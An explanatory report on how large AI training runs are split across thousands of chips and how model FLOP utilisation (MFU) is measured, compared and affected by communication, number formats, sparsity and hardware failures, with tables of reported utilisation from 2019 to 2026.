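# FLOP utilisation and communication overhead as limits on large AI training runs

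## How a training run is spread over thousands of chips

Developers train large AI models on clusters of thousands of specialised chips that all work on one model at the same time. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, or comparable accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They mostly multiply large matrices, and this work is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Every chip has a peak throughput, which is its rated maximum speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group's database of AI models, gives 30–50% of peak as the typical range for large training runs and attributes the shortfall to memory bottlenecks and network delays, among other causes.

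A training run's utilisation is the fraction of its chips' peak FLOP rate that it achieves. The shortfall from peak may limit the growth of training runs, and the "red-queen" claim holds that keeping the shortfall from getting worse takes ever more engineering work. Whether either is true depends on how much data the chips must exchange during training, which depends on how engineers divide the work.

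### One training step

A language model is a stack of layers, each consisting mainly of matrices of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training adjusts them in many small steps. Each step starts with a batch of training text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). In the forward pass, the model runs the batch through its layers in order and outputs predictions. The loss measures how far these predictions are from the real text. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with a slight change in each parameter. Finally, an algorithm called the optimizer uses the gradient to update the parameters.

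The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and the backward pass twice as much, so a whole step takes about 6.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* (2025), a guide to training on GPU clusters, gives 4–60 million tokens as the usual batch size for recent language models. Meta's first Llama model was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took about 350,000 steps at one batch per step. DeepSeek used 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million, or roughly 230,000 steps. Each step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so in ordinary training chips can share the work within a step but cannot work on different steps at the same time.

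### Why one chip is not enough

Memory is the first obstacle. In the most common mix of number formats, each parameter takes up 16 bytes during training: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that the optimizer keeps. For a model with 405 billion parameters, Hugging Face calculates a total of 6,480 gigabytes (GB). An NVIDIA H100, a standard training chip of the mid-2020s, has 80 GB, so these values alone would fill 81 of them. Training also needs memory for activations, which are intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again, and this memory grows with the batch size.

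The other obstacle is time. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on around 16,000 GPUs for about two months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* (2024). A single chip working at the same rate would have needed about 2,700 years. Training runs rarely exceed six months, since the hardware and software may be obsolete by then and no company wants to release an outdated model. Developers have mostly added chips to training runs instead of running them for longer. In 2017 the first Transformer, the design on which today's language models build, needed 8 GPUs for 12 hours.

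### Collective operations

Chips that share a step produce partial results that other chips need. They exchange these results mostly through collective operations, in which a whole group of chips takes part. Four types of collective operation account for most of the traffic in training.

| Operation | What each chip holds before | What each chip holds after |
|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | Its own version of a list of numbers | The sum of all the versions |
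| Reduce-scatter | Its own version of a list of numbers | One slice of the sum |
| All-gather | One slice of a list | The whole list |
| All-to-all | A separate piece for every other chip | The pieces addressed to it |

If two chips hold the lists (1, 2) and (3, 4), an all-reduce leaves their sum, (4, 6), on both. A reduce-scatter leaves 4 on one chip and 6 on the other, and an all-gather then puts (4, 6) on both. An all-reduce is therefore equivalent to a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather, and some of the methods below perform these two steps at different times. Usually no central machine does the adding. In a ring arrangement, for example, each chip adds its own numbers to those it receives from one neighbour and passes the result to the next. A collective operation cannot finish until every chip in the group has joined it, so one late chip delays the whole group.

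### Ways of dividing the work

**Data parallelism** splits the batch across chips. Each chip holds a complete copy of the model and runs the forward and backward passes on its own share of the text. An all-reduce then averages the gradients so that every copy makes the same update. This happens once per step, and the amount of data sent depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) calls data parallelism "nearly free" in training slides that rank the methods by overhead. However, it does not reduce the memory the model needs on each chip. JAX's *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of a 2025 online textbook from Google DeepMind, calculates that a TPU with 96 GB could hold at most about 9 billion parameters this way, even at only 10 bytes per parameter.

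**Sharded data parallelism** (FSDP or ZeRO) also gives each chip different text, but each chip stores only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer data. Just before a layer runs, an all-gather assembles its full weights on every chip, and the chip discards them after use. The weights are gathered again for the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter then gives each chip the summed gradient for its own slice. The chips therefore exchange data at every layer. Hugging Face puts the total traffic at 1.5 times that of plain data parallelism, and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) gives the same factor. If the chips process their text in several portions (micro-batches) per step, the gathering normally repeats for each one. Versions that shard only the optimizer data, or only the optimizer data and gradients, avoid the extra traffic but save less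 memory.

**Tensor parallelism** splits individual weight matrices across chips. Each chip holds some of the columns or rows of a matrix and computes its part of the layer's output for the same text, and an all-reduce then adds up the partial results. The chips exchange activations in this way after every one or two matrix multiplications. The usual arrangement requires two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so a 100-layer model needs 400 for every micro-batch.

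**Pipeline parallelism** splits the stack of layers, so one chip might hold layers 1–4 and the next layers 5–8. Each chip sends its activations to the next, and gradients travel back the same way. These messages pass between pairs of chips only at the boundaries between stages, and they need little bandwidth. However, the later chips sit idle until the earlier ones have finished. Engineers reduce this idle time, called the "pipeline bubble", by sending many micro-batches through in close succession. With *p* stages and *m* micro-batches, a simple schedule leaves each chip idle for (*p* − 1)/*m* of the time it spends computing, so 8 stages and 32 micro-batches add idle time equal to 22% of computing time. Even infinitely fast links would not remove it. More elaborate schedules, such as DeepSeek's DualPipe, fill most of the gaps by cutting the backward pass into smaller pieces and rearranging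 them.

**Expert parallelism** applies only to mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An MoE layer contains many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so each MoE layer needs one all-to-all to send tokens to the chips that hold their experts and another to return the results. Because the traffic depends on the router's choices, model designers sometimes restrict them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, sends each token to experts on at most four servers.

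For very long texts, engineers may also split a single sequence across several chips. Those chips must then exchange data in the attention part of each layer, which relates the text's tokens to one another.

Large runs combine several of these methods. Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, was trained on 4,096 GPUs (64 × 8 × 8) with 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism. According to Epoch AI, combining moderate degrees of several methods moves less data than using a high degree of one, because the data movement each method causes grows with its own degree, while the number of chips grows with the product of all the degrees.

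### Overlap and exposed communication

A chip can keep computing while it sends or receives data, and much of the skill in running a cluster lies in arranging this overlap. In data parallelism, the backward pass starts with the last layer, so that layer's gradients are ready first, and their all-reduce can run while the chip computes the gradients of earlier layers. Suppose a step needs 10 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication. The step takes 14 seconds if the two run one after the other and 10 if they overlap completely. If only 3 seconds of the communication overlap with computation, the step takes 11 seconds. The remaining second is exposed communication, during which the chip does no computation. *Hardware Scaling Trends and Diminishing Returns in Large-Scale Distributed Training* (Fernandez, Wehrstedt and colleagues, 2024) defines the term this way, and Fan and colleagues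 measure it the same way.

Chips can exchange data while they compute, as long as the computation doesn't need the data being sent. In sharded data parallelism, the next layer's weights are already stored in slices across the chips, so a chip can fetch them while it computes the current layer. In tensor parallelism, the next operation needs the data being sent, so it has to wait. Engineers can reduce the wait by splitting a multiplication into smaller ones and sending each result as it finishes, but small multiplications use the chip less efficiently.

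Sources differ on whether hidden communication slows computation. Fernandez and colleagues write that data transfers use separate parts of the GPU, such as dedicated copy engines, and can run in parallel with computation. Hugging Face, after more than 4,000 experiments on up to 512 GPUs, warns that common communication software also uses the processors that do the arithmetic, which slows them down. Fan and colleagues describe both kinds of transfer, so the answer probably depends on the hardware and settings. Where communication and computation share processors, exposed time understates how much communication slows training.

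### Links inside and outside a high-bandwidth domain

Manufacturers join chips into groups with very fast connections, called high-bandwidth domains, and a slower network joins the groups. In the cluster that Fan and colleagues used, each domain contains 72 GPUs, and each GPU has 900 GB per second of bandwidth inside its domain and a nominal 100 GB per second to the outside. The gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter. Sending them once from one chip would take about 0.16 seconds over the fast links and 1.4 seconds over the slow ones.

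Domain size varies widely between designs. In many NVIDIA clusters, a domain is a single server with eight GPUs. Google's TPU v5p comes in pods of up to 8,960 chips. Within a pod, each chip has a bandwidth of about 90 GB per second in each direction along each of three axes, but the network between pods provides only about 6.25 GB per second per chip, according to the JAX chapter.

Engineers therefore keep tensor parallelism, which Argonne National Laboratory calls "chatty", on the fast links wherever possible. When Hugging Face extended it from one eight-GPU server to two, performance typically fell by around 43%, whereas the same change with pipeline parallelism reduced performance by 14%. For a run on 12,288 GPUs, Fan and colleagues kept the token exchange between experts inside 72-chip domains, using 64 chips in each. They sent less urgent exchanges over the slower network, including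 the gradient averaging at the end of each step and the expert weights, which the chips requested well before they needed them.

### The compute identity

However engineers divide the work, the total amount of arithmetic in a run, its training compute, is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak throughput × utilisation × time

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim et al.) describes two ways to estimate how much compute it took to train a model. One multiplies the chip-time used by the chip's peak speed and the utilisation. The other counts the operations from the size of the model and the amount of data. Epoch AI's documentation applies the first method to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained for roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA V100s. The V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds,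 so with an assumed utilisation of 30%, the run comes to about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Since the four quantities are multiplied together, a proportional loss in any one of them reduces the total FLOP by the same proportion. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, running for 100 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At 20% utilisation they perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵, as many as 5,000 chips would at 40%. To make up the difference, the developer would need another 100 days or another 10,000 chips. Even a drop from 40% to 36% wastes the equivalent of 1,000 chips, which the developer must still buy and power.

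Training compute is the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the training time and utilisation, so growth can come from any of the four. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its breakdown of that growth because the sample and the trend were both small. But utilisation can fall as a cluster grows, because more chips mean more communication and, for a fixed batch, less computation on each chip to overlap with it. If doubling a cluster lowered its utilisation from 40% to 30%, the developer would pay for twice the chips and get one and a half times the compute.

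## What FLOP utilisation measures and what it leaves out

When developers report the utilisation of a training run, they usually mean its model FLOP utilisation (MFU). Google researchers introduced this measure in *PaLM* (Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues, 2022), a paper about a large language model of the same name. MFU compares the arithmetic that the model's mathematics requires at the observed training speed with the combined peak throughput of the chips:

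MFU = (tokens per second × required FLOP per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

A run at an MFU of 40% would go 2.5 times as fast if every chip spent all its time on the required arithmetic at its rated speed. The numerator depends only on the model and how many tokens it processes per second, so extra operations by the chips do not raise MFU.

### From tokens per second to a percentage

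Training a model with *N* parameters takes about 6*N* FLOP per token. The forward pass takes 2*N*, because the chip multiplies each weight by one number and adds the product to a running total. The backward pass takes 4*N*, because each weight matrix needs two matrix multiplications, each the same size as the one in the forward pass. One computes the gradient for the weights, and the other computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the chip needs to continue to the previous layer.

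This count leaves out the core of attention, which multiplies activations by one another and involves no parameters. In each layer, the model compares a token with the *T* tokens of the sequence and then computes a weighted sum over them. It does this in *H* parallel "heads", each of which works with lists of *Q* numbers. The comparison takes 2*HQT* FLOP per token and the weighted sum another 2*HQT*. Over *L* layers this comes to 4*LHQT* in the forward pass, and the backward pass again takes twice as much. PaLM's full formula, which *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) restates, is therefore:

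required FLOP per token = 6*N* + 12*LHQT*

For example, *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a test of a model the size of GPT-3 on 64 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. The model had 175 billion parameters, 96 layers and an *H* × *Q* of 12,288.

- Each step processed 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 131,072 tokens, in 13.75 seconds. That is about 9,530 tokens per second.
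- The parameters require 6 × 175 billion = 1.05 trillion FLOP per token. Attention requires 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 = 0.03 trillion, for a total of 1.08 trillion.
- At 9,530 tokens per second, the model required about 1.03 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.
- An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats, so 64 of them have a peak of 2.00 × 10¹⁶.

The MFU is 1.03 ÷ 2.00, or about 51.5%. The paper's slightly more exact count gives 51.4%. PaLM's formula somewhat overstates the computation needed for attention, because a token in a language model attends only to itself and the tokens before it, which is about half the sequence on average. Counting only that half gives a slightly lower MFU for the same run.

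### Three measures that resemble MFU

**Hardware FLOP utilisation** (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including repeated ones. Most repetition comes from activation recomputation, which saves memory by discarding activations during the forward pass and calculating them again when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter per token to about 8.

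The 175-billion-parameter model in the example took 18.13 seconds per step with full recomputation and 13.75 seconds with a combination of methods that repeats only the attention calculations. Speed rose by 32%, and MFU rose similarly, from 39% to 51%. HFU barely changed, from about 52% to 52.8%, because the slower version kept the chips equally busy repeating calculations, so anyone comparing training runs by HFU would miss the improvement.

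**GPU utilisation**, as monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi display it, is the share of time in which the chip is running any program, so a chip waiting for its memory or for other chips can count as fully busy. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained small language models on six types of GPU and recorded both GPU utilisation and MFU. MFU averaged around 1% with one text per batch and 28–44% with 128. GPU utilisation on NVIDIA chips was already 40–55% with a single text, and on an AMD MI210 it was 100% for every batch size. A data centre that reports 95% GPU utilisation may therefore have almost any MFU.

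**Scaling efficiency** compares throughput per GPU on a large cluster with that on a smaller one, rather than with the hardware's peak. *Reducing Activation Recomputation* reports that MFU fell from 56.0% to 54.2% when training of a 530-billion-parameter model was extended from 280 GPUs to 2,240, a scaling efficiency of 97%. A fall from 20% to 19.4% would also have given 97%, so a run can have high scaling efficiency while using little of its GPUs' peak throughput.

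### The number format in the denominator

Chips multiply numbers faster when each number has fewer bits. An NVIDIA H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion FLOP/s in BF16, a 16-bit format, and about 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in FP8, an 8-bit format. MFU therefore depends on which peak the developer divides by.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives a throughput of 390 TFLOP/s per GPU for Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest model in its family, which Meta trained in FP8 on about 32,000 GPUs. Meta did not convert this into a percentage. If the GPUs were H100s, utilisation was 39% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak. Meta reported 38–43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained in BF16, so utilisation either stayed about the same or fell by about half between the two models, depending on whether Behemoth is measured against the 16-bit peak or the peak for the format it was trained in.

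The 8-bit percentage shows how much of the chip's fastest usable arithmetic went into training, while the 16-bit percentage measures real speed in a unit that stays the same when the format changes. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the 16-bit peak even for training in 4-bit formats. It calls the result "BF16 MFU" and notes that this measures effective throughput, not how busy the 4-bit hardware is. Such a figure could in principle exceed 100%.

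A faster number format can speed up training and lower MFU at the same time. Suppose a 16-bit run has an MFU of 40% and takes 10 seconds per step, of which the chips spend 6 on matrix multiplications and 4 on everything else, including exposed communication. If an 8-bit format halves the time for the multiplications and changes nothing else, a step takes 7 seconds and training is 43% faster. MFU rises to 57% against the 16-bit peak but falls to 29% against the 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. The other 4 seconds now make up 57% of the step instead of 40%. Faster chips have the same effect if their links and memory do not speed up as well.

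### What counts as required work

For an MoE model, *N* must be the number of active parameters, those that a given token uses. Beam, which Reflection AI released in November 2026, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% during steady pretraining, measured against the 16-bit peak. Counting all the parameters would have given an impossible 450%. Reflection's count also leaves out the input embedding, a lookup table that requires no multiplication.

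MoE models tend to have a lower MFU than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The chips must store and update all 501.3 billion of Beam's parameters and exchange their gradients, but only the arithmetic for the 23.4 billion used for each token counts towards MFU. Expert parallelism also adds all-to-all exchanges. An MoE model can still be a good choice, because MFU measures how fast the chips perform the required FLOP, not how much the model learns from each one. Meta switched to MoE for Llama 4 because such models reach higher quality with the same number of training FLOP.

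Many developers also drop the attention term and use 6*N* alone. The resulting error depends mainly on sequence length and model width. For a standard Transformer of width *h* (the *H* × *Q* of the formula), attention increases the count by a fraction of roughly *T*/6*h*. This was less than 3% in the 175-billion-parameter example, and Reflection puts it at about 2% for Beam's pretraining, where tokens attend only to others in the same document. Attention matters much more for smaller models. *ForgeTrain* (2026) calculates a share of 18.8% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the dimensions in *Format-Aware Fusion* imply 22% for a model with about 7.5 billion parameters (without embeddings) and sequences of 8,192.

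Attention can account for most of the work when sequences are long. At the end of its pretraining, Llama 3.1 405B trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens. At that length, PaLM's formula gives 3.2 trillion FLOP per token for attention and 2.4 trillion for the parameters, so 6*N* would miss more than half of the total. Reflection leaves attention out of its formula, which probably explains part of the fall in Beam's reported utilisation, from 21% in pretraining to 13.7% in a later stage with a context of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% in one with 512,000. Reflection warns readers to make the accounting consistent before treating such differences as differences in efficiency.

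Some training runs include computation outside the main model, and the utilisation figure depends on whether this is counted. *Innata-0* (2026), which describes a system that generates video, reports utilisation of both 25.28% and 31.04% for the same run. The higher figure includes the computation done by a second network, which compresses the video before it reaches the main model. Training does not change this network, but the run cannot proceed without it, so both ways of counting are defensible.

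### Failures, restarts and slow machines

Developers usually measure MFU while training is running normally, so the figure leaves out time lost to failures. A failed chip typically stops the whole job, because the other chips cannot finish their collective operations without it. The operators replace the machine, restart the software and load the latest checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and optimizer data. The chips then have to repeat any steps they had completed since that checkpoint.

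Pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, on up to 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted 466 times over a 54-day period. Planned maintenance and changes caused 47 of the interruptions, and the other 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults accounted for about 78% of the unexpected ones. Even so, Meta kept the effective training time, the share of elapsed time spent on useful training, above 90%. Only three interruptions needed significant manual work, and automation handled the rest.

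An unexpected interruption every three hours is normal for a cluster of this size. If chips fail independently and each stops the job once every *M* hours on average, a job on *N* chips averages *M*/*N* hours between failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) tested this on 11 months of data from two of Meta's clusters. Jobs on 8 GPUs averaged 47.7 days between failures, and jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours. From the failure rate across the larger jobs, the paper projects 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and about 14 minutes for 131,072.

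Newer data make it possible to check the rule over a wider range. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs in South Korea. Reflection counted 103 recoveries in the 20.2 days that Beam's pretraining had use of its cluster. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with 32,000 GPUs and gives an estimate for 100,000. For each cluster, multiplying the number of chips by the time between interruptions gives the chip-hours per interruption.

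| Cluster or run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lablup's B200 cluster | 504 | 78 hours | 39,000 |
| Meta research clusters, 1,024-GPU jobs | 1,024 | 7.9 hours | 8,100 |
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta, recurring training job | about 32,000 | 2.6 hours (with 8 GPUs per server) | 83,000 |
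| Meta, estimate | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

If the rule held exactly and all chips were equally reliable, the values in the last column would all be the same. They vary by a factor of ten, partly because operators count different events, but they don't steadily decline as clusters grow. The rule therefore seems roughly right, and a cluster ten times as large should have about ten times as many interruptions.

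The training time lost depends on how long each interruption lasts. At 32,000 GPUs, Meta still had 95–97% effective training time. At 100,000, according to Salpekar and colleagues, a conventional restart takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves 8 of every 18 minutes for training, or 44%. They calculated this from the failure rate and a few restart tests, since experiments at that size are very expensive. Restarts also take longer on larger clusters. Opening all the connections between the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Meta's new method restarts only the group of machines that contains the failed one while the others continue to train. It cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%.

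Beam's report shows how far MFU and delivered compute can diverge on a smaller cluster. After a failure, the median time to the first new step was 9.7 minutes, but training needed another 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal speed. These slow periods reduced the average MFU over all executed steps from 21% to 18%. Only 77.0% of the run's 21.9 days went into steps that the final model kept, partly because Reflection used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 days. Over the whole period, the run therefore used about 0.18 × 0.77 = 14% of peak. An estimate from the 23.8 trillion training tokens gives a similar figure, about 13%. Someone who put 21% and 21.9 days into the compute identity would overestimate Beam's training compute by half or more. Some of the losses were avoidable, since the share of useful time rose to 92.3% in the last 3.4 days, after a set of fixes.

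Slow machines are harder to find than broken ones because one can hold back thousands of chips without producing an error message. MFU falls, but a slow network would lower it in the same way. In the Korean cluster, operators noticed slow machines only when they compared the speeds of different training sessions. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a machine from a job. Lablup cites a study in which 59% of jobs on 512–1,024 GPUs had machines that slowed down, with an average delay of 35%. In another study it cites, stragglers (chips that finish late) wasted 10.4% of all GPU hours. The main causes were uneven pipeline stages and pauses in the software, and faulty hardware played a smaller role. Llama 3.1's throughput also varied by 1–2% over the day because the chips slowed down in the midday heat.

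### Comparing two MFU figures

Utilisation figures from two runs are comparable only if they are calculated on the same basis. Both must use the peak for dense matrices in the same number format. NVIDIA's specifications often also list a peak for matrices in which half the entries are zero, which is twice as high. Both counts of required FLOP must treat attention and any additional networks the same way and exclude recomputation. The time periods must also match, since steady running, all executed steps and the full calendar time give different results. If a report gives tokens per second, the number and type of chips, and the model's dimensions, readers can recalculate MFU on a common basis.

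Even when MFU is calculated on a common basis, a difference need not come from communication. Dense and MoE models differ for the reasons above, and so do long and short sequences. Software can also matter as much as hardware. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with two widely used training programs, on the same 16 GPUs with the same links between them, and tuned each program over 15 rounds. The best step took 1.50 seconds with one program and 0.44 seconds with the other, so MFU differed by a factor of 3.4.

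## Whether utilisation has stayed constant across large runs

Since 2019, developers have reported MFU between about 20% and 55% for large training runs, while the largest of those runs grew from a few hundred chips to about 32,000. In an essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guessed that better system software might have made training up to 20 times as efficient. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied in February 2026 that MFU in large runs had barely changed, varying by less than a factor of two in six years. The commenter cited 30% for Megatron-LM (2019), 46% for PaLM (2022), 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for MegaScale (both 2024), and 39% for Llama 4 (2025).

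Byrnes took up the point in a revised essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), which keeps the factor of 20 only for improvements on a crude first version, with the hardware and training setup held fixed. Byrnes now expects a company's utilisation to look about the same to outsiders each year as its models get bigger. Byrnes has no experience of training language models and calls this an impression, so the case for constancy depends on the utilisation figures.

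### Checking the five figures

The 30% for Megatron-LM describes a single GPU. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, ran a model with 1.2 billion parameters on one NVIDIA V100 as a baseline for larger tests, and it sustained 39 trillion FLOP/s (TFLOP/s), or 30% of peak. One GPU has no other chips to wait for, so this figure cannot show how well utilisation holds up against communication. Their largest configuration, a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, sustained 15,100 TFLOP/s in total:

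- 15,100 ÷ 512 = 29.5 TFLOP/s per GPU
- 29.5 ÷ 39 = a scaling efficiency of 76%
- 76% of 30% = a utilisation of about 23%

NVIDIA's *MegatronLM*, a web page about the same work, gives scaling efficiencies of both 76% and 74% for the 512 GPUs, and the lower value would make the MFU 22%. It also gives 77% for the same model on eight GPUs. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from splitting each layer across eight GPUs in one server, and running 64 such groups with data parallelism lowered efficiency by only about three more percentage points. Shoeybi and colleagues also recomputed activations after every layer. If their operation count includes this repeated work, the MFU was nearer 17%.

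The other four figures are sound but describe different things. PaLM's 46% and Llama 3.1's 38–43% come from the pretraining of finished models. MegaScale's 55% comes from a speed test of ByteDance's training system with a 175-billion-parameter model. Llama 4 Behemoth's 39% comes from a speed that Meta published while the model was still in training, and it holds only when measured against the 16-bit peak.

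The commenter's range of 30–55% spans a factor of 1.8. Correcting Megatron-LM's figure to 23% raises this to 2.4, or to 2.0 without MegaScale's speed test. With the correction, utilisation also appears to roughly double by 2022, whereas a series starting at 30% looks nearly flat.

### Reported utilisation from 2019 to 2026

Google's benchmarking document for its TPU v4 chips lists MFU for PaLM and three earlier models: OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher, and MT-NLG from Microsoft and NVIDIA. For DeepSeek-V3, MFU can be calculated from the developer's figures. The model has 37 billion active parameters, so training it on a trillion tokens requires 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, excluding attention. This took DeepSeek about 180,000 chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. That comes to 343 TFLOP/s per chip, or 35% of the 16-bit peak.

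The table measures every run against the 16-bit peak. The useful speed per chip is MFU multiplied by that peak.

| Run | Chips | Model | Training format | MFU | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (2019) | 512 V100 | Dense | 16-bit | 22–23% | 29 | Scaling test; may include recomputation |
| GPT-3 (2020) | V100, number not listed | Dense | 16-bit | 21% | 26 | Google's comparison |
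| Gopher (2021) | 4,096 TPU v3 | Dense | 16-bit | 32% | 39 | Google's comparison |
| MT-NLG (2022) | 2,240 A100 | Dense | 16-bit | 30% | 94 | Google's comparison |
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | Dense | 16-bit | 46% | 127 | Pretraining |
| MegaScale (2024) | 12,288 A100 | Dense | 16-bit | 55% | 172 | Speed test |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100 | Dense | 16-bit | 38–43% | 380–430 | Pretraining, several configurations |
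| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2,048 H800 | MoE | 8-bit | 35% | 343 | All pretraining chip-hours; no attention |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (2025) | About 32,000, probably H100 | MoE | 8-bit | 39% | 390 | Speed during training |
| EngGPT2 (2026) | Up to 512 A100 | MoE | 16-bit | 21% | 66 | Pretraining average |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300 | MoE | 16-bit | 21% | 473 | Steady pretraining; no attention |

Utilisation has not been strictly constant. The four earliest runs in the table reached 21–32%, the dense models from PaLM to Llama 3.1 reached 38–55%, and the MoE models have reached 21–39%. But utilisation has changed far less than the number of chips or the speed of each chip. Beam had about the same MFU in 2026 as Megatron-LM's 512-GPU test in 2019, but it used 12 times as many chips, each doing 16 times as much useful work per second, so the whole cluster was about 190 times as fast.

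Better software, as well as better chips, contributed to the rise in utilisation up to 2024. MT-NLG, with about 530 billion parameters, reached 30% on 2,240 A100s. In 2022 tests of methods to reduce activation recomputation, a model of about the same size reached 54% on the same number of A100s, so better software had nearly doubled the hardware's useful speed.

### Beam and EngGPT2

The two lowest recent figures come from developers who described their training in unusual detail. Reflection AI trained Beam on GB300s, NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, 2.3 times that of an H100. Each rack connects 72 GPUs with fast links, and Reflection used 64 of them and kept the rest as spares. It split attention and the experts only across GPUs in the same rack, where each GPU has 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth, counting both directions. Pretraining did not use activation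 recomputation. Despite these favourable conditions, MFU was 21% in steady running, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. Reported MFU fell to 13.7% and 7.7% in the long-context stages, although part of that decline comes from leaving attention out of the FLOP count.

EngGPT2 is a much smaller model from the Italian company Engineering Group, with 16 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *EngGPT2*, report utilisation for each stage of training:

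| Stage | GPUs (A100) | Chip-hours | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 512 | 235,000 | 21% average, 31% at best |
| Long-context training | Up to 512 | 2,000 | 14% |
| Mid-training | 64 | 12,000 | 8% |
| Fine-tuning and alignment | 16–64 | 4,000 | Well below 10% |

The pretraining average is plausible. Training about 3.2 billion active parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens requires 4.9 × 10²² FLOP, excluding attention, which is 18% of the GPUs' peak capacity over 235,000 chip-hours. If the run had sustained its best rate of 31% throughout, it would have needed about 76,000 fewer chip-hours, saving about €150,000 at the developer's assumed price of €2 per chip-hour.

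### Sparsity, new chips, cluster size or tuning

Cluster size is the weakest explanation for these low figures. EngGPT2 had the same MFU on at most 512 GPUs as Beam had on 6,144, and its MFU fell to 8% in mid-training, when it used only 64. Ciarfaglia and colleagues attribute that drop to the way they processed and masked the data. Llama 3.1, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had about twice the MFU of either model. A larger cluster may still lower utilisation within a given setup, but this comparison can't isolate that effect because the setups differ.

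Both models are sparse, meaning they use only a small share of their parameters for each token, and there is good evidence that sparsity lowers MFU. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), a paper from Amazon, combines two formulas. One predicts a model's loss from its size, sparsity and training data. The other predicts its MFU on a given cluster, with an average error below 15% in each series of test runs. For a fixed number of training FLOP, the sparsest models always had the lowest predicted loss, up to the limit of the data, where 98.5% of parameters were inactive for each token.

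The result changed when the hardware and time were fixed instead, at four servers with NVIDIA B200 GPUs for five days. The plan that was best in theory required 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and models with more than 96% of their parameters inactive ran too inefficiently to finish in time. The servers' 32 GPUs have a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.1 × 10²² FLOP over five days, so utilisation at 96% inactive was about 11%. The extra work in a sparse model includes sending tokens to their experts and back and starting many small computations. With this overhead included, the best design was less sparse than the sparsity limit and had a slightly lower loss than the sparsest design.

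Sarkar and colleagues fitted the loss formula to models with at most 2.7 billion active parameters. Small models tend to use chips less efficiently, so their 11% utilisation figure does not predict the utilisation of Beam, in which 95% of the parameters are inactive. But it shows that utilisation can be very low even on a cluster of 32 GPUs, where there is no communication between thousands of chips. Their results also show that accepting a lower MFU for the sake of sparsity can be worthwhile, but only up to a point.

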